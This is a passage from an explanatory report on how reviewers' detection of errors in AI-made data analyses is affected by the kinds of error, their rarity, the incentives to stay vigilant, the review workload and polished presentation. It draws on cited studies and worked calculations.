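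These studies are large but only loosely relevant to the manager. They cover general code, most of it unrelated to data analysis, and the checkers can't detect whether a program answers the right question. A program with an unused input may still give the correct result, while the join that counted Baker twice would probably pass without a warning. The 2025 study also used models that are now old, including a version of ChatGPT from April 2023, and nobody ran the code, so the models couldn't fix errors that a test run would have exposed.

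Even so, the studies support Improta and colleagues' point that developers built their checking habits and tools around human code, and that those habits may lead them to look for the wrong problems if AI code fails in other ways.

### Evidence that people and models go wrong in similar ways

Not all the evidence points to a difference. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The study used answers from more than 1,700 people and two AI models, one of which was run at three levels of reasoning effort.

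For each wrong answer, the researchers had an AI model make small edits to a program that solved the puzzle correctly, and kept the versions that produced exactly the same wrong answer. They found such a version for about half of the answers. An edited program shows what rule the solver might have had in mind, such as "colour the rightmost shape red" when the real rule was "colour the rarest shape red".

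People and models both tended to settle on rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both groups was relying on the wrong feature, as in the rightmost-shape example. It made up 45 percent of the human errors that the method could explain and between 43 and 64 percent of the models' errors, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from AI errors, but for the two most accurate set-ups, the classifiers did not reliably beat chance.

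If errors in data analysis followed the same pattern, the mix of errors in human work might be a better guide to AI errors than the finance study implies. But the puzzles are a poor test of the difference that matters most for review, because the researchers filtered the answers to focus on misunderstandings rather than slips in carrying out a rule. That makes sense for studying reasoning, but it removes many of the careless errors that AI models might make less often than people.

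Some differences remained after this filtering. Skipping a single drawing or colouring step explained about 12 percent of human errors but only 2 to 9 percent of the models' errors. People and models also struggled with different puzzles, and the models were much more similar to each other than to people in which puzzles were hard for them. So a model can make a familiar kind of error where a reviewer wouldn't expect one.

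### What this does to the detection rate

The manager can estimate the effect on her colleague's detection rate only by reweighting the incomplete human figures for each kind of error. Panko's rough estimates of detection rates range from about 90 percent for slips to about zero for omissions, and the students in Allwood's study showed a similar gap when they checked their own work.

These figures allow a rough calculation using the error mixes from Panko's two spreadsheet tasks. Errors in the wall-building task were 53 percent omissions, 44 percent logic errors and 3 percent mechanical errors, and those in the other task were 31, 45 and 23 percent. The calculation assumes that reviewers find 90 percent of mechanical errors and 50 percent of logic errors, and that an AI model makes no mechanical errors but makes the other two kinds in the same proportions. The table shows the results for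 two detection rates for omissions, since Panko's "about zero" may be too low.

| Task | Omissions found | Overall rate, human mix | Overall rate without mechanical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-building | 0 percent | 25 percent | 23 percent |
| Wall-building | 25 percent | 38 percent | 36 percent |
| Other task | 0 percent | 44 percent | 30 percent |
| Other task | 25 percent | 51 percent | 40 percent |

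The overall rate falls in every row, but how far it falls depends on how many typos people made and how easily reviewers spot them. The rate barely changes on the wall-building task, where people made few typos. If reviewers find only 60 percent of mechanical errors, the rate in the third row falls from 37 to 30 percent.

Omissions affect the overall detection rate even more. If the AI model in the third row also made no omissions, only logic errors would be left and the rate would rise to 50 percent, higher than for human work. The evidence on whether AI makes fewer omissions is mixed. The finance agent skipped data cleaning that many human teams did, which may or may not count as an omission, while the models in the puzzle study skipped single steps less often than people. The manager therefore can't assume that fewer typos will lower her colleague's detection rate. She would have to count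 the omissions in a sample of AI-made forecasts.

The human figures also don't include a separate detection rate for some of the errors that persist in stronger models. Panko's categories don't cover misinterpreting how two variables are related or drawing a conclusion the numbers don't support. If a fifth of the errors in the AI-made forecasts are of these kinds, the colleague's overall detection rate could vary by 20 percentage points, depending on whether he finds all of them or none.

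## Does the share of wrong analyses change how many errors reviewers catch?

If an AI model makes the same kinds of error as the manager's old team but makes them less often, her colleague may catch a smaller share of them. After twenty forecasts with no errors, he may read the twenty-first less closely or want stronger evidence before he questions a number. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people looking at images.

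### Rare targets in images

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later studies found the same effect with luggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards.

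The rarity of a particular kind of target can matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time on 92 percent of occasions, but spotted items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time on only 27 percent. A reviewer who often finds bad joins might likewise miss invented data if they have hardly ever seen any.

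In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that as targets became rarer, people wanted more evidence before they called an item a target and gave up sooner when they had found nothing. Their ability to tell targets from other items stayed the same.

### Ability and readiness to flag

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well a reviewer can tell wrong formulas from correct ones from how much evidence he requires before flagging one. Suppose each formula the colleague reads seems more or less suspicious to him. Wrong formulas seem more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. He flags any formula that exceeds some threshold of suspicion.

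His ability, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong formulas and that of correct ones, measured in standard deviations. His threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A *c* of zero is neutral, and a positive *c* is cautious, meaning that he needs more evidence before he flags anything. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

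detection rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table keeps his ability at 1.5 and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, *c* = 0 | Φ(0.75) = 77 percent | Φ(−0.75) = 23 percent |
| Cautious, *c* = 0.75 | Φ(0) = 50 percent | Φ(−1.5) = 7 percent |

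The reviewer now misses half of the errors instead of a quarter, although he is just as good at telling correct analyses from wrong ones. A manager who looked only at his detection rate would conclude that his skills had declined.

Caution can also be sensible. If 50 of 1,000 formulas are wrong, the neutral threshold catches 39 errors but wrongly flags 215 correct formulas, while the cautious one catches 25 and wrongly flags 63. If a reviewer considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad, his best threshold is the one that produces the fewest total mistakes, *c* = ln((1 − *b*)/*b*)/*d*′, where *b* is the share of formulas that are wrong. When a quarter are wrong, this is almost exactly the cautious threshold in the table. When 5 percent are wrong, *c* rises to about 2, and he catches only 11 percent of the errors. The neutral threshold is then best only if he considers a missed error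 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so it matters whether the manager has told him how bad a missed error is.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review of the evidence, supports the threshold explanation. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches in which 1 to 30 percent of trials had a target and searches in which 40 to 60 percent did. People's thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations more cautious when targets were rare, while their ability showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

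*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* disputes that caution is the main cause. It argues that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare, so they miss them. If so, giving the colleague shorter sessions would help more than asking him to flag more readily.

### Experiments on labelling cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), participants did a task somewhat closer to review, looking at pictures of white blood cells one at a time and deciding whether each was cancerous.

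The researchers first reanalysed two 2021 experiments with students. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it, but before each block of images they learned what share of the cells was cancerous. In one experiment, 39 students labelled 21 blocks of 48 images, in which 25, 50 or 75 percent of cells were cancerous. In the other, 57 students labelled two blocks of 80 images at 50 percent, then twelve more blocks at either 10 or 90 percent.

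In both experiments, students missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms as the share of cancerous cells rose. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51 percent of them. When 90 percent were cancerous, they wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy cells.

The second study was a field experiment with 290 workers on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. A third of the images gave workers immediate feedback and counted towards the prizes. The researchers measured performance on the other two thirds, which gave no feedback and always contained 20 percent cancerous cells. They varied only the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images.

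When the share of cancerous feedback images was also 20 percent, workers missed about 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. The midpoints of those ranges correspond to a *d*′ of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 0.4, so these workers had roughly the same ability as the reviewer in the example. When half the feedback images were cancerous, workers missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones. The images used to measure performance had the same mix in both conditions, so the workers' expectations seem to have changed their detection rate.

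Some workers gave a probability for each cell instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the feedback images, whose answers they knew, to correct the workers' tendency to give probabilities that were too low. After this correction, groups of nine missed about 9 percent of cancerous cells, with about 3 percent false alarms, whereas groups of nine answering yes or no missed 28 percent. So the workers had noticed signs of cancer in many cells they would have called healthy. A reviewer who can mark a formula as "probably fine, but check" may report similar doubts.

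Adding reviewers can increase the number of missed errors if they decide by majority. When 10 percent of cells were cancerous, groups of seven students missed more of them than students working alone, because each student was slightly more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to catch it. If three reviewers each find 49 percent of errors and miss them independently, a majority vote catches 48.5 percent, but 87 percent are found by at least one reviewer. A manager with several reviewers should therefore follow up anything that any of them flags, although she will get more false alarms, and the gain will be smaller than in this example because reviewers will miss some of the same errors.

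### From images to analyses

Signal detection theory applies to any yes-or-no judgement from uncertain evidence, so it doesn't limit the effect to images. But reviewing an analysis differs from judging images in ways that could weaken the effect or change how it works.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards caution was much larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In studies of road hazards and face matching, this shift appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more borderline cases as targets when real targets became rare. Office reviewers seldom learn straight away what they missed, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

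However, the students who missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells received no feedback during those blocks. They knew only that 10 percent of the cells were cancerous. A colleague who has heard that the new AI model is 98 percent accurate similarly expects errors to be rare, even if nobody tells him whether his own judgements were right.

Reviewers of analyses can also gather more evidence, whereas someone looking at a picture of a cell has only the information in the picture. The colleague can recalculate a total or compare it with the accounts. If he sees that the agent reported sales of 1,300 and the accounts show 1,000, he will flag the error even if his threshold is cautious. The greater danger is that he expects no error and never makes the comparison. His *d*′ would then fall too, because it depends on how much he checks. Panko's students found fewer errors when they chose when to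 stop, which suggests that stopping early leads to missed errors in spreadsheet review as well.

Some evidence from tasks that require more judgement also suggests that people check less carefully when errors are rarer. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with help from an AI. Those with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed more alert. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Neither study isolates the effect of the error rate, because a better or more confident AI also changes what people see. In an experiment with an emissions table, the AI's early reliability made no detectable difference. We can reasonably expect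 reviewers to become somewhat less vigilant when errors are rare, but the miss rates from image studies are a poor guide to how much.

### Are AI-made analyses wrong more or less often?

The colleague will become more cautious only if he comes to expect fewer errors. A spreadsheet with seeded errors always contains errors, and working spreadsheets usually do too. Panko reports that intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94 percent of them.

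AI error rates vary widely with the task. On SDABench, GPT-5.4 was wrong on 5 percent of descriptive questions and 65 percent of predictive ones. In the image experiments, 5 percent would count as low prevalence, while 65 percent is above the 50 percent researchers usually treat as normal. A reviewer who checked only descriptive answers might flag too few as wrong, and one who checked only predictive answers might flag too many.

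A reviewer probably checks both sales summaries and forecasts. Suppose he reviews 90 summaries and 10 forecasts, and the AI model gets 5 percent of summaries and 65 percent of forecasts wrong. He should expect 4.5 wrong summaries and 6.5 wrong forecasts, so 11 percent of the analyses are wrong overall, but 59 percent of the wrong ones are forecasts. If he expects the same error rate for every analysis, he will trust the forecasts too much. Telling him the error rate for each type of task could help.

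It is also unclear whether reviewers respond to the share of formulas that are wrong or the share of files that contain an error. In the experiments where people built spreadsheets, about 4 percent of cells were wrong, so wrong formulas can be rare even when almost every file has one. The image experiments don't show which share matters, because each picture was a single item. If reviewers respond to the share of wrong formulas, errors were already rare in the human work they checked, and switching to AI may change their catch rate less than the manager fears.

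### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers may also check less because they rarely find errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company might therefore rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the better AI, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps its staff engaged.

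Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is therefore wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). If the employer pays only for correct final output, effort affects the reviewer's pay only when the AI is wrong, which becomes less likely as the AI improves.

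Suppose a careful check takes effort the colleague values at $10 and catches 60 percent of errors, and he catches none without checking. The manager can't see how hard he works, so she pays a bonus for every analysis that turns out to be correct. If 20 percent of analyses are wrong, checking raises his chance of the bonus by 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $83 to make checking worthwhile. If 2 percent are wrong, checking adds only 1.2 points, and the bonus must be at least $833. She would pay almost all of that money for analyses that were correct before he looked at them.

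Yin and colleagues prove that for simple rules like this one, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complex rules, such as a bonus for reaching an accuracy target, may cost less, but the required payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

The result depends on the manager paying for correct output. She could instead pay $833 for each confirmed error, which would average only $10 per analysis. But the colleague would be paid about once every 83 analyses, which few employees would like, and someone would have to confirm each error.

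Yin and colleagues propose planting errors at a known rate and paying the manager for each one he catches. With an error planted in one analysis in ten, a bonus of $167 per catch would be enough, however accurate the AI became. Planting would also make errors less rare, as the balanced feedback did for the DiagnosUs workers. It resembles one of the few remedies that worked in the laboratory. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and being forced to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms. Planted errors work best if reviewers can't tell them from real ones.

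The payment model assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and weigh effort against money. Salaried staff with professional standards may check carefully without a bonus, and they may also misjudge the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds such misjudgements to the theory by having workers choose their effort partly according to how capable they think the AI is. Pay may not fully solve the problem either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

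### A lower detection rate can still mean less risk

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily leave the manager with more undetected errors. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the number of undetected errors as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the probability that each is wrong and *d* is the probability that a reviewer detects the error. The table applies this formula to 1,000 analyses from a less accurate AI model and 1,000 from a more accurate one.

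| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Caught by the reviewer | 120 | 6 |
| Wrong after review | 80 | 14 |

The reviewer's detection rate has halved, but he misses 14 wrong analyses instead of 80. If he removes every wrong analysis he catches and raises no false alarms, the share of approved analyses that are wrong falls from about 9 percent to 1.4 percent. Even if he caught nothing, only 20 wrong analyses would remain.

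A smaller improvement in the AI makes up for less of a drop in the manager's detection rate. If the number of wrong analyses fell only from 200 to 100, he would miss more errors than before once he caught fewer than 20 percent of them. Severity matters too, since 14 serious errors could do more harm than 80 small ones.

Using the old 60 percent would still mislead her, because she would expect 8 wrong analyses to get through with the more accurate model when the true number is 14. She couldn't correct this from the number of errors her colleague reports, since 6 caught errors could mean a very accurate AI model and a careful reviewer, or a somewhat less accurate model and a careless reviewer.

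She might also ask whether full review is still worth his time. If each check takes an hour, he spends about 8 hours per error caught with the less accurate model and 167 with the more accurate one. It might be better for him to fully check only forecasts, where the AI model is more often wrong.

These comparisons hold the number of analyses fixed, but as Naito points out, a more accurate AI can also increase the volume of work. If the company responded to the better model by ordering 6,000 analyses instead of 1,000, and the error and detection rates stayed the same, 84 wrong analyses would go undetected, slightly more than with the less accurate model.

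## What happens to review when there is far more to check?

The students who found 63 percent of the errors had 45 minutes for one small spreadsheet. Suppose the manager's colleague has ten hours a week for checking, enough for ten analyses at an hour each. If the AI model starts producing fifty analyses a week and his hours stay the same, he can spend twelve minutes on each or check one in five properly. Either way, he will find well under 60 percent of the errors in the team's work. The exact share depends partly on how quickly his detection rate falls when he speeds up.

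### Reading faster

The usual advice for code inspection is to read 100 to 200 lines an hour. In his 2007 paper on spreadsheet testing, Panko collected studies that compared different speeds. The table shows two of them, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

| Study | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 16 | 0.8 |
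| | 150 | 12 | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Faster inspectors found far fewer errors per line, but in Russell's data they found about as many per hour as slower inspectors because they covered more code.

These figures show an association, but speed may not be the whole cause. Inspectors have to stop and record each error they find, so code with many errors takes longer to read. They may also read simple code faster, and simple code probably has fewer errors. Both would produce the pattern in the table even if speed had no effect on the detection rate.

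*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) dealt with some of these problems. It analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written using the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers review their own work. Review speed was still linked to the share of errors removed after accounting for programmers' ability and other factors. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found nearly two thirds of the errors in designs and more than half of those in code. However, the study did not assign review speeds at random, and people may check their own work differently from how a colleague would.

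In data from Weller that Panko also reports, teams of four found about 50% more errors per line than teams of three. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 inspections of a commercial product at Lucent. Team size made no significant difference to how many errors the reviewers found. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and it didn't vary reading speed. But if the benefit of an extra reviewer can shrink this much under random assignment, the benefit of slow reading might shrink too.

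Two other comparisons suggest that time does matter. Panko's students found fewer errors when they could choose when to stop. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, but it doesn't depend on how difficult the next application is, so it avoids the main problem with the inspection data.

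Everyday review is often much faster than recommended. Inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) read about 630 lines an hour, which the paper describes as consistent with experience in industry. In one organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), programmers reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14 percent of the errors, while colleagues who inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68 percent. The gap overstates the effect of slowing down, because the slower reviewers were also checking someone else's code.

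### Twelve minutes each, or one in five?

The manager needs to know what share of the errors in all fifty analyses her colleague finds, which is the effective detection rate. If he spends an hour on each of ten analyses picked at random and finds 60 percent of their errors, the effective rate is 0.2 × 60 percent, or 12 percent.

For twelve-minute reviews, she needs an assumption about how errors turn up over time. A simple one is that each minute of checking finds the same share of the errors that remain. If he finds 60 percent in an hour, the share he finds in *t* minutes is

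*d*(*t*) = 1 − 0.4^(*t*/60)

which gives 17 percent for twelve minutes. The same assumption fits Panko's two groups surprisingly well. Starting from 63 percent in 45 minutes, it predicts 51 percent in 32 minutes, and the students who chose when to stop found 52. Two points are weak support for a curve, especially one that she has to stretch down to twelve minutes.

The assumption also leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand an analysis before checking it. If the reviewer needs ten minutes to work out what question the analysis answers and where the data came from, a twelve-minute review leaves two minutes for finding errors.

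| How he spends the ten hours | Effective detection rate |
|---|---|
| One hour on each of ten, picked at random | 12 percent |
| Twelve minutes on each of fifty, no set-up time | 17 percent |
| Twelve minutes on each, if speed has the effect it had in Russell's data | 13 percent |
| Twelve minutes on each, ten of them for set-up | 4 percent |

Under this model, skimming everything is better only if the reviewer needs less than about four minutes of set-up per analysis. That might be enough for fifty versions of the same weekly report, but probably not for fifty different questions. Skimming is also a poor way to notice that an analysis should have used another method.

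Careful checks may also help correct analyses the reviewer hasn't read. AI runs in the finance study often made identical choices, so an unsuitable method he finds in one analysis may also appear in the forty unread ones. If someone then searches those for it, ten careful reviews could remove more than 12 percent of the errors.

He can do better still by choosing which ten to check. Suppose the fifty are 45 sales summaries, of which 5 percent are wrong, and 5 forecasts, of which 65 percent are wrong. These are GPT-5.4's error rates on descriptive and predictive questions. On average, 5.5 of the fifty analyses are wrong. If he checks all five forecasts and five summaries, he sees 3.5 of the wrong ones and catches 2.1, an effective rate of 38 percent.

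Panko was sceptical of checking only the risky parts of a spreadsheet. He argued that ordinary formulas outnumber the obviously risky ones by tens to one, so they probably contain more errors in total. In this example, choosing which analyses to check works because forecasts are thirteen times as likely to be wrong as summaries. The manager gains much less if she can't identify a group that is so much more likely to be wrong than the rest.

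### When volume cancels better accuracy

Ordering more analyses can cancel the gain from a better AI model, even if the reviewing colleague catches the same share of errors. For example, if the share of analyses with errors falls from 20 percent to 4 percent while volume rises fivefold, the number with errors stays the same. The colleague will also catch a smaller share of those errors if their hours don't increase, because carefully checking ten analyses picked at random now covers a smaller fraction of the total.

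| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses per week | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong before review | 2 | 2 |
| Effective detection rate | 60 percent | 12 percent |
| Wrong after review | 0.8 | 1.8 |

With five times as many analyses and one-fifth the error rate, there are still two wrong analyses a week. The reviewer now catches far fewer of them, so the number he misses more than doubles. To bring that number back to 0.8 a week, the error rate would have to fall to about 1.8 percent, an elevenfold improvement instead of a fivefold one.

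The analyses are still more reliable than before, since 3.5 percent are wrong after review instead of 8 percent. The company also gets 48 correct analyses a week instead of 8 before review. If a wrong analysis does little harm, the trade may be worthwhile. But if a single bad forecast could lead to a disastrous purchase, the total number of wrong analyses matters more than the percentage.

The manager could hire another reviewer, but that may not help for long if volume keeps growing. In Naito's model, total review time is the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If this total grows by 30 percent a year, doubling review capacity means reviewers fall behind only 2.6 years later (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito hasn't calibrated the model on real organisations, and it applies to fields such as patents, where anyone can submit work. But the manager decides how many analyses her team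 orders, so she can also limit the number.

### A company that doubled its output

Most data on what happens when volume rises come from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the product.

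He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI increased each developer's output about 1.5-fold. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

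| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| An automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it later handled about 310. Human reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310, so the number without a human comment rose from about 61 to 245. These counts are approximate because the percentages and the volume figure may not start from exactly the same months. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

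Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

One reading is that review kept up. Reviewers may have approved simple changes quickly and saved their comments for those that needed them, while automated reviewers caught some of the rest. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones received about 9 percent more human comments.

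The other reading is that more errors went unnoticed. Developers reverse a change only after someone discovers a problem with it, and a high merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes corrected old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop but don't rule out a slower decline.

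The figures show that human review became thinner, but not whether it became less effective. The company could find out with an independent count of errors. Experienced programmers could re-inspect random samples of changes from 2024 and 2026 without knowing the dates, including changes that colleagues had approved without comment. Comparing the errors they found with those the original reviewers had flagged would give an estimated detection rate for each period. A stable rate would mean that review had stayed as effective. If the rate fell while the number of missed errors per change stayed the same, better code had offset weaker review. Records linking each later failure to the change that caused it would also help, as would records of the time reviewers spent on each change.

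Other studies of pull requests report conflicting trends. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines fell across 224 organisations, for AI-assisted and other changes alike. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged changes made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments than changes made by humans. Comment counts are a crude measure of review, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add.

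### What reviewers report

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected blog posts and Reddit threads about code review and used AI models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then built a theory from these claims, largely by hand. Many of the writers describe the colleague's dilemma. They say a reviewer with too many changes to check starts "skimming, not reading", or gets tired and approves work without really checking it. Some say they now spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and find reviewing more draining.

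These accounts suggest that volume could lower a detection rate in two ways. The reviewer has less time for each item and may also lose the motivation to use that time well. The twelve-minute calculation accounts only for the lost time, so it may overestimate the detection rate of a reviewer who spends all ten hours skimming.

But the accounts don't measure how many errors anyone missed. People who write about code review online may have unusually strong opinions, some work for companies that sell review tools, and an AI model may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as claims for others to test. Their own analysis of public projects also gives some evidence against a steady decline in review. In mid-2025, over half of merged AI-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which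 stayed at about 14 percent.

One earlier study links workload to errors that reviewers missed. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch the flaw, and developers who had done more reviews in total were less likely to catch it. This is also an association, since the busiest reviewers may have received the hardest changes, but it fits what reviewers report.

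An analytics team may find it even harder than a software team to tell whether review has kept up. Programmers can often test a change against a known correct result, and a faulty program may crash or annoy its users. Panko points out that spreadsheets seldom have an independent correct answer to compare with. If a reviewer approves a forecast with a wrong growth rate, the team may blame the market when sales miss the forecast months later.

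## Does polished presentation make errors harder to find?

A reviewer with twelve minutes for an analysis has to decide quickly how closely to read it. He can see at a glance whether the columns line up, the labels make sense and the commentary reads well. In a person's work, these details may be useful signs of accuracy, because an analyst who rushed the layout may also have rushed the formulas. They may be much less useful for checking an AI model's work, because a model tends to produce tidy tables and smooth commentary whether its numbers are right or wrong.

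The argument relies on three claims. The first, that reviewers trust polished work more, has some experimental support. The second, that polished human work is more often correct, is plausible but largely untested. The third is that polish is a weak sign of correctness in AI-generated work. Individual cases support this, such as the neat table of 25 rows that came from a faulty join, but a few cases aren't enough to measure how weak the link is.

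### What a reviewer loses when everything looks tidy

Suppose the manager's old team made 100 forecasts and 20 were wrong. Careless analysts made most of the wrong forecasts, so 12 of those 20 were untidy, compared with 16 of the 80 correct ones. Her colleague read the untidy forecasts closely and caught 75 percent of the errors in them. He skimmed the tidy forecasts and caught 40 percent of the errors. The AI model's forecasts are wrong just as often, but they all look tidy.

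| | Old forecasts, untidy | Old forecasts, tidy | AI-made forecasts, all tidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Share wrong | 43 percent | 11 percent | 20 percent |
| Wrong ones he catches | 9 | 3.2 | 8 |

The reviewer caught 61 percent of the wrong forecasts when people made them and catches 40 percent now that AI does. If he ignored appearance and closely read 28 AI-made forecasts picked at random, he would catch about 50 percent. He couldn't recover the rest without spending more time, because he used to rely on untidiness to find the files that were most often wrong. So even a reviewer who knows that polish doesn't indicate accuracy may catch a smaller share of errors than he did in human work.

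### Do people trust work that looks good?

People tend to judge things more favourably when they are easy to take in. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) describes research in which people rated faces with one clear emotion as more trustworthy than faces with a mixture, and found cluttered displays less trustworthy. Psychologists attribute this to fluency, which for a text, table or piece of code means how easily it reads, whether or not it is correct. Based on this research, the paper suggests that attractive charts are also trusted more, but it doesn't report a test of this.

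Reithel, Nichols and Robinson asked developers how confident they were that each of four spreadsheets was correct, as *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) recounts. The developers were more confident in a large, nicely formatted spreadsheet than in small, poorly formatted ones, although a large spreadsheet has more places for errors. The spreadsheets differed in size as well as formatting, and a long spreadsheet may look thorough simply because it is long. Confidence also doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would find, since a confident reviewer might still check every formula.

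*Spreadsheet Guardian* tested a tool that warns people when they break a spreadsheet's rules while changing it. Participants were overconfident, possibly because most of them liked how the spreadsheet looked, but the study didn't test that explanation. It also doesn't fit well with the finding that people without the tool were more confident that their changed version was correct, even though they thought the spreadsheet was harder to maintain than people with the tool did.

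The 1996 experiment by Galletta and colleagues measured error detection, but it varied how the spreadsheet was displayed rather than how neat it looked. Each student saw the same one-page spreadsheet in one of five formats. Four combined paper or screen with visible or hidden formulas, and the fifth was a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

Students who worked on paper found more of the planted errors than those who worked on a screen, but they took longer, so the extra time may explain their advantage. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. The special printout didn't help students find errors, although it seemed to reduce false alarms. The experiment doesn't show whether a tidy forecast hides errors, but it suggests that a layout designed to help reviewers may not increase the number of errors they find.

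### Is tidy human work more often correct?

*New Guidelines For Spreadsheets* (2008) quotes Conway and Ragsdale's belief that the spreadsheet design that communicates its purpose most clearly will usually also be the most reliable and the easiest to audit.

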